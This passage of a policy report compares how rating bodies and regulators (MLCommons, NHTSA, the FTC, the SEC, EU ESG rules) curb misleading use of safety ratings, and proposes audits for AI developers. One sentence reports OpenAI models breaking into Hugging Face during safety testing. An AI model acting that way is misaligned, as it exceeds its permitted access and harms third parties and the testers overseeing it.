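MLCommons's terms would have ruled out several claims IBM made about its transparency scores. IBM put its perfect marks in three categories directly under a headline, but MLCommons allows a company to state only the overall grade or link to the full results. IBM also cited a rating of Granite 3.3 on a page about newer models. Under MLCommons's terms, any change that affects how a system answers makes it a different system, so the newer models would need new tests.

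Even a correct AILuminate grade needs some explanation. MLCommons grades most systems against a reference system built from small, openly available models. If the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts, the grades work out like this:

| Grade | Share of unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Below 1% |
| Good | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Above 3% |
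| Poor | Above 6% |

One chatbot that MLCommons rates "Good" can give three times as many unacceptable answers as another with the same rating. MLCommons describes "Good" in one place as the minimum acceptable level of safety and in another as a competitive level, which is the description an advertiser would prefer.

The ban on comparisons with other benchmarks stops a company from mixing incompatible numbers, but it would also apply to a critic who wanted to show that two raters disagree about a model. The study that compared Leapfrog's hospital grades with federal star ratings was useful because it made this kind of comparison.

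#### Penalties that fit a safety rating

MLCommons invites people to report violations of the AILuminate terms but lists no specific penalties there. It does list penalties for MLPerf, a benchmark of computing speed. Under the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, an offender has three business days to take down the offending material. MLCommons can then demand a correction, announce the violation publicly, refuse the company's future submissions, or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

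Refusing future submissions is a threat to a chip maker that wants to show off its speed. It would work less well for safety ratings, because a developer that expects a poor grade might be glad to be left out. A public correction next to the developer's grade would be a better penalty.

The law also limits how far a rater can enforce its terms. MLCommons relies partly on its ownership of the AILuminate name, but trademark law generally allows people to refer truthfully to a product by its name. A company that quotes a genuine grade without the required date may therefore be acting legally, even if it violates the rater's rules.

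#### Tesla and the five stars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars. In 2013 Tesla claimed that its Model S had earned 5.4 stars. The agency then tightened its advertising guidelines, stating that it gives no rating above five (Claims Journal, 2013).

NHTSA's current rules, in its *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines*, address many ways to exaggerate a true result. Advertisers should not call a car "safest", "perfect" or "best in class" based on its stars. If they show the driver's rating for a frontal crash, they should show the front passenger's as well. They should also display, directly beneath the stars, any safety concern the agency has identified.

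Frontal crash ratings and overall scores should be compared only between cars of the same body style whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds. In the frontal test, the agency drives a car into a fixed barrier, which resembles a crash with another car of the same weight. So a small car can do well in that test and still protect its driver less than a heavy SUV would protect its own if the two collided.

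On 7 October 2018 Tesla wrote that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle NHTSA had ever tested. Ten days later the agency's chief counsel sent Elon Musk a cease-and-desist letter. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the agency also said it would ask the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the claim was unfair or deceptive.

Tesla refused to withdraw the claim. Its deputy general counsel replied that the company had given customers fair and objective information for comparing five-star cars. Fox Business' *Cease-and-desist* reports Tesla's argument that no other vehicle had matched the Model 3's figure. The agency objected to the conclusion customers would draw, since its tests can't show that a midsize sedan is safer than a larger SUV. KSL NewsRadio's *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested* (2019) reports that the claim was still on Tesla's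 website in August 2019.

NHTSA can also take stronger measures. It can place a "Buyer Alert" beside a car's rating, issue a press release, remove the rating in serious cases, or refer the matter to the Justice Department. But removing a rating also takes correct information away from buyers, so any rater would find it awkward to threaten this.

NHTSA doesn't rank cars that have the same number of stars. FLI gives both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C but also publishes their scores to two decimal places, so OpenAI could advertise its lead without misquoting anything. A rater that doesn't want companies to advertise small differences could publish a margin of error with its scores and forbid rankings within that margin.

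#### The FTC and TRUSTe

Regulators can act against the rater as well as the advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of deceiving consumers about its checks. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged that it failed to carry out more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and January 2013.

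TRUSTe had also given its clients standard text for their privacy policies that described it as a nonprofit. It became a for-profit company in 2008 but didn't make clients update the text, so their websites continued to call it a nonprofit. In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its checks and from giving others wording that misrepresents them. An AI rater that gives developers ready-made text to put beside a badge could create the same problem.

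TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each alleged missed check. The payment was probably less of a deterrent than the risk of future penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation of the order.

The case was about what TRUSTe had told the public. A certifier that openly described equally weak checks would not have made the same false promise. Similarly, the judge in the Leapfrog case objected mainly to the gap between the hospital grades and Leapfrog's description of them. Laws against deception can therefore require a rater to do what it says it does, but they don't set a minimum standard for its checks.

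#### Ratings in investment advertisements

US investment advisers can advertise a rating of themselves only under certain conditions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The rating must come from an unrelated party that produces ratings in the ordinary course of business. If that party used a survey, the adviser needs good reason to believe that it was equally easy to answer favourably or unfavourably. The advertisement must clearly show the date of the rating and the period it covers. It must also identify the rater and disclose any payment connected with obtaining or using the rating.

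*Additional Observations Regarding Advisers’ Compliance with the Advisers Act Marketing Rule* (2025), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how advisers fell short of the rule. Some paid to use a rater's logo and didn't say so. Others put the disclosures in small print or behind a link, or claimed a rating for a range of years that included one in which they hadn't received it. The staff don't report how common these failures were.

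The conditions cover ratings of the adviser, so they don't apply to an AI developer or to an adviser who tells clients that Anthropic has the best safety grade. General rules against misleading advertisements would still apply to that adviser. The conditions are still a good model for AI because they cover both payment and dates. The table below compares how the three sets of rules treat some common practices.

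| Practice | MLCommons | NHTSA | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the date of a rating | Not allowed | No general rule | Not allowed |
| Quoting only the best category | Not allowed | Allowed for some tests, with the paired results | No specific rule |
| Using an old rating for a changed product | Not allowed | Advertiser should say which vehicles the rating covers | Date must be clear |
| Calling the product "safest" | No specific rule, but claims must be clear and correct | Not allowed | No specific rule |
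| Hiding a payment to the rater | No specific rule | No specific rule | Not allowed |

### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The European Union has regulated ESG raters under Regulation 2024/3005 since July 2026. To operate in the EU, they generally need permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which then supervises them.

The regulation separates rating from businesses that could influence it. For example, a rater can't sell consulting services from the same legal entity. It must also publish its methods and explain whether its rating measures the risks to a company, the company's effects on the world, or both. The explanation addresses the confusion of savers who mistook ratings of financial risk for ratings of good conduct.

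The EU's regulation on ESG ratings might cover a rater that sold investors an AI governance score as part of an ESG rating. But the EU didn't write it for AI safety ratings, and it is poorly suited to tests of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

A similar law would affect AI raters differently. Gray Swan might have to move its tracker into a separate company from its testing and training services. That would protect the tracker's staff from some day-to-day pressure, although the two companies could still have the same owners. The law would do little about FLI's conflict, because FLI campaigns for policies instead of selling advice, but it could require FLI to state prominently that some of its indicators reward support for particular policies.

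The regulation lets ESG raters choose their own methods. This approach would suit AI, where nobody yet knows the best way to measure safety, but it also allows a rater to comply fully and still publish a poor rating. By December 2026 the rules had applied for only five months, too short to show whether they had improved ESG ratings.

### What mandatory audits could add

Disclosure rules for raters wouldn't give FLI a way to verify what companies say. An auditor with a legal right to see internal records could check whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported the results correctly, and followed its own safety framework.

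State lawmakers have taken an interest in audits. The state laws that FLI showed its reviewers as context include Illinois SB 315 and safety laws in California and New York. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A register would help the state notice if several clients complained about the same auditor, though it wouldn't prove that an auditor is competent.

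FLI treats independent audits as good practice. It credits Anthropic with committing to outside audits of its safety framework, and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta establish audits of theirs. But when audits are voluntary, developers can choose what the auditor sees. They can also drop a voluntary commitment more easily than a legal duty, and four leading developers weakened their voluntary pledges to pause development.

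An auditor can detect false safety claims by checking a random sample. If a developer makes 100 factual claims about its safety work and ten are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random and can recognise a false one has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to pick the sample, because a developer that chose it could leave out all ten false claims.

Better evidence would improve existing ratings. FLI's reviewers could give more credit for tests that an auditor has confirmed than for tests that only the company has described. SaferAI, which rates written frameworks, could also report whether an auditor found that the developer followed its framework.

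Companies can also use audits as marketing. Customers may take "independently audited" to mean that a product is safe, even if the auditor checked only that the company had followed its own weak policy. For example, they could easily misread IBM's certificate for its AI management system this way. A law could reduce the confusion by requiring companies to publish an audit's scope and main findings wherever they advertise that they passed.

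### Cost, capture and outdated methods

#### Cost

Thorough testing is expensive, and outside testers are already struggling to do it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Larger tests also need more computing power than many testers can afford.

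Developers control the first two obstacles. A law could guarantee auditors a minimum period and their own connection. This would delay some releases, which would hurt developers in a competitive market, but it wouldn't require expensive new tests. The cost of computing power is harder to avoid. Developers could share it through a levy, and lawmakers could exempt small companies. A $1 million audit would cost 10% of revenue for a developer with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for one with $10 billion.

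More testing can also create risks. Axios notes that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during safety testing. Auditors who run dangerous models would need secure systems, which would add to the cost.

#### Capture

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do when bond issuers pay them. The small number of experts makes this worse, because the people best able to test a frontier model may have worked for its developer or may hope to.

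The usual proposal is for a public agency to assign auditors and pay them from a levy, so that a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one. Rules could also require auditors to disclose past work for a developer and to wait before taking a job there.

These measures would help, but an agency can still come under pressure. The World Bank's leaders pressed staff to improve China's rank even though China was not paying for it. Audit reports therefore need enough detail for outsiders to challenge them, even if some test questions and security information must stay confidential.

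#### Outdated methods

A law that names a particular test may keep it in use after it stops being informative. The version of AILuminate that MLCommons describes covers only single questions and answers, in English and French. It doesn't test agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If a government required a "Good" grade on that version, a developer could meet the requirement with an agent whose most dangerous behaviour the test doesn't cover.

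Lawmakers can instead specify what an auditor must find out, such as whether a developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release, and let the auditor choose the test. They could also set a date to review each requirement. This flexibility makes the rules less predictable, since a developer may not know which test it will have to pass.

Advance notice would make changes in scoring methods easier to accept. Leapfrog explained its harsher scoring rule in a document that few visitors opened. An AI rater or auditor could announce a new method months ahead, explain it beside the grade, and show how the old results would have looked under it. A serious new danger might justify shorter notice.
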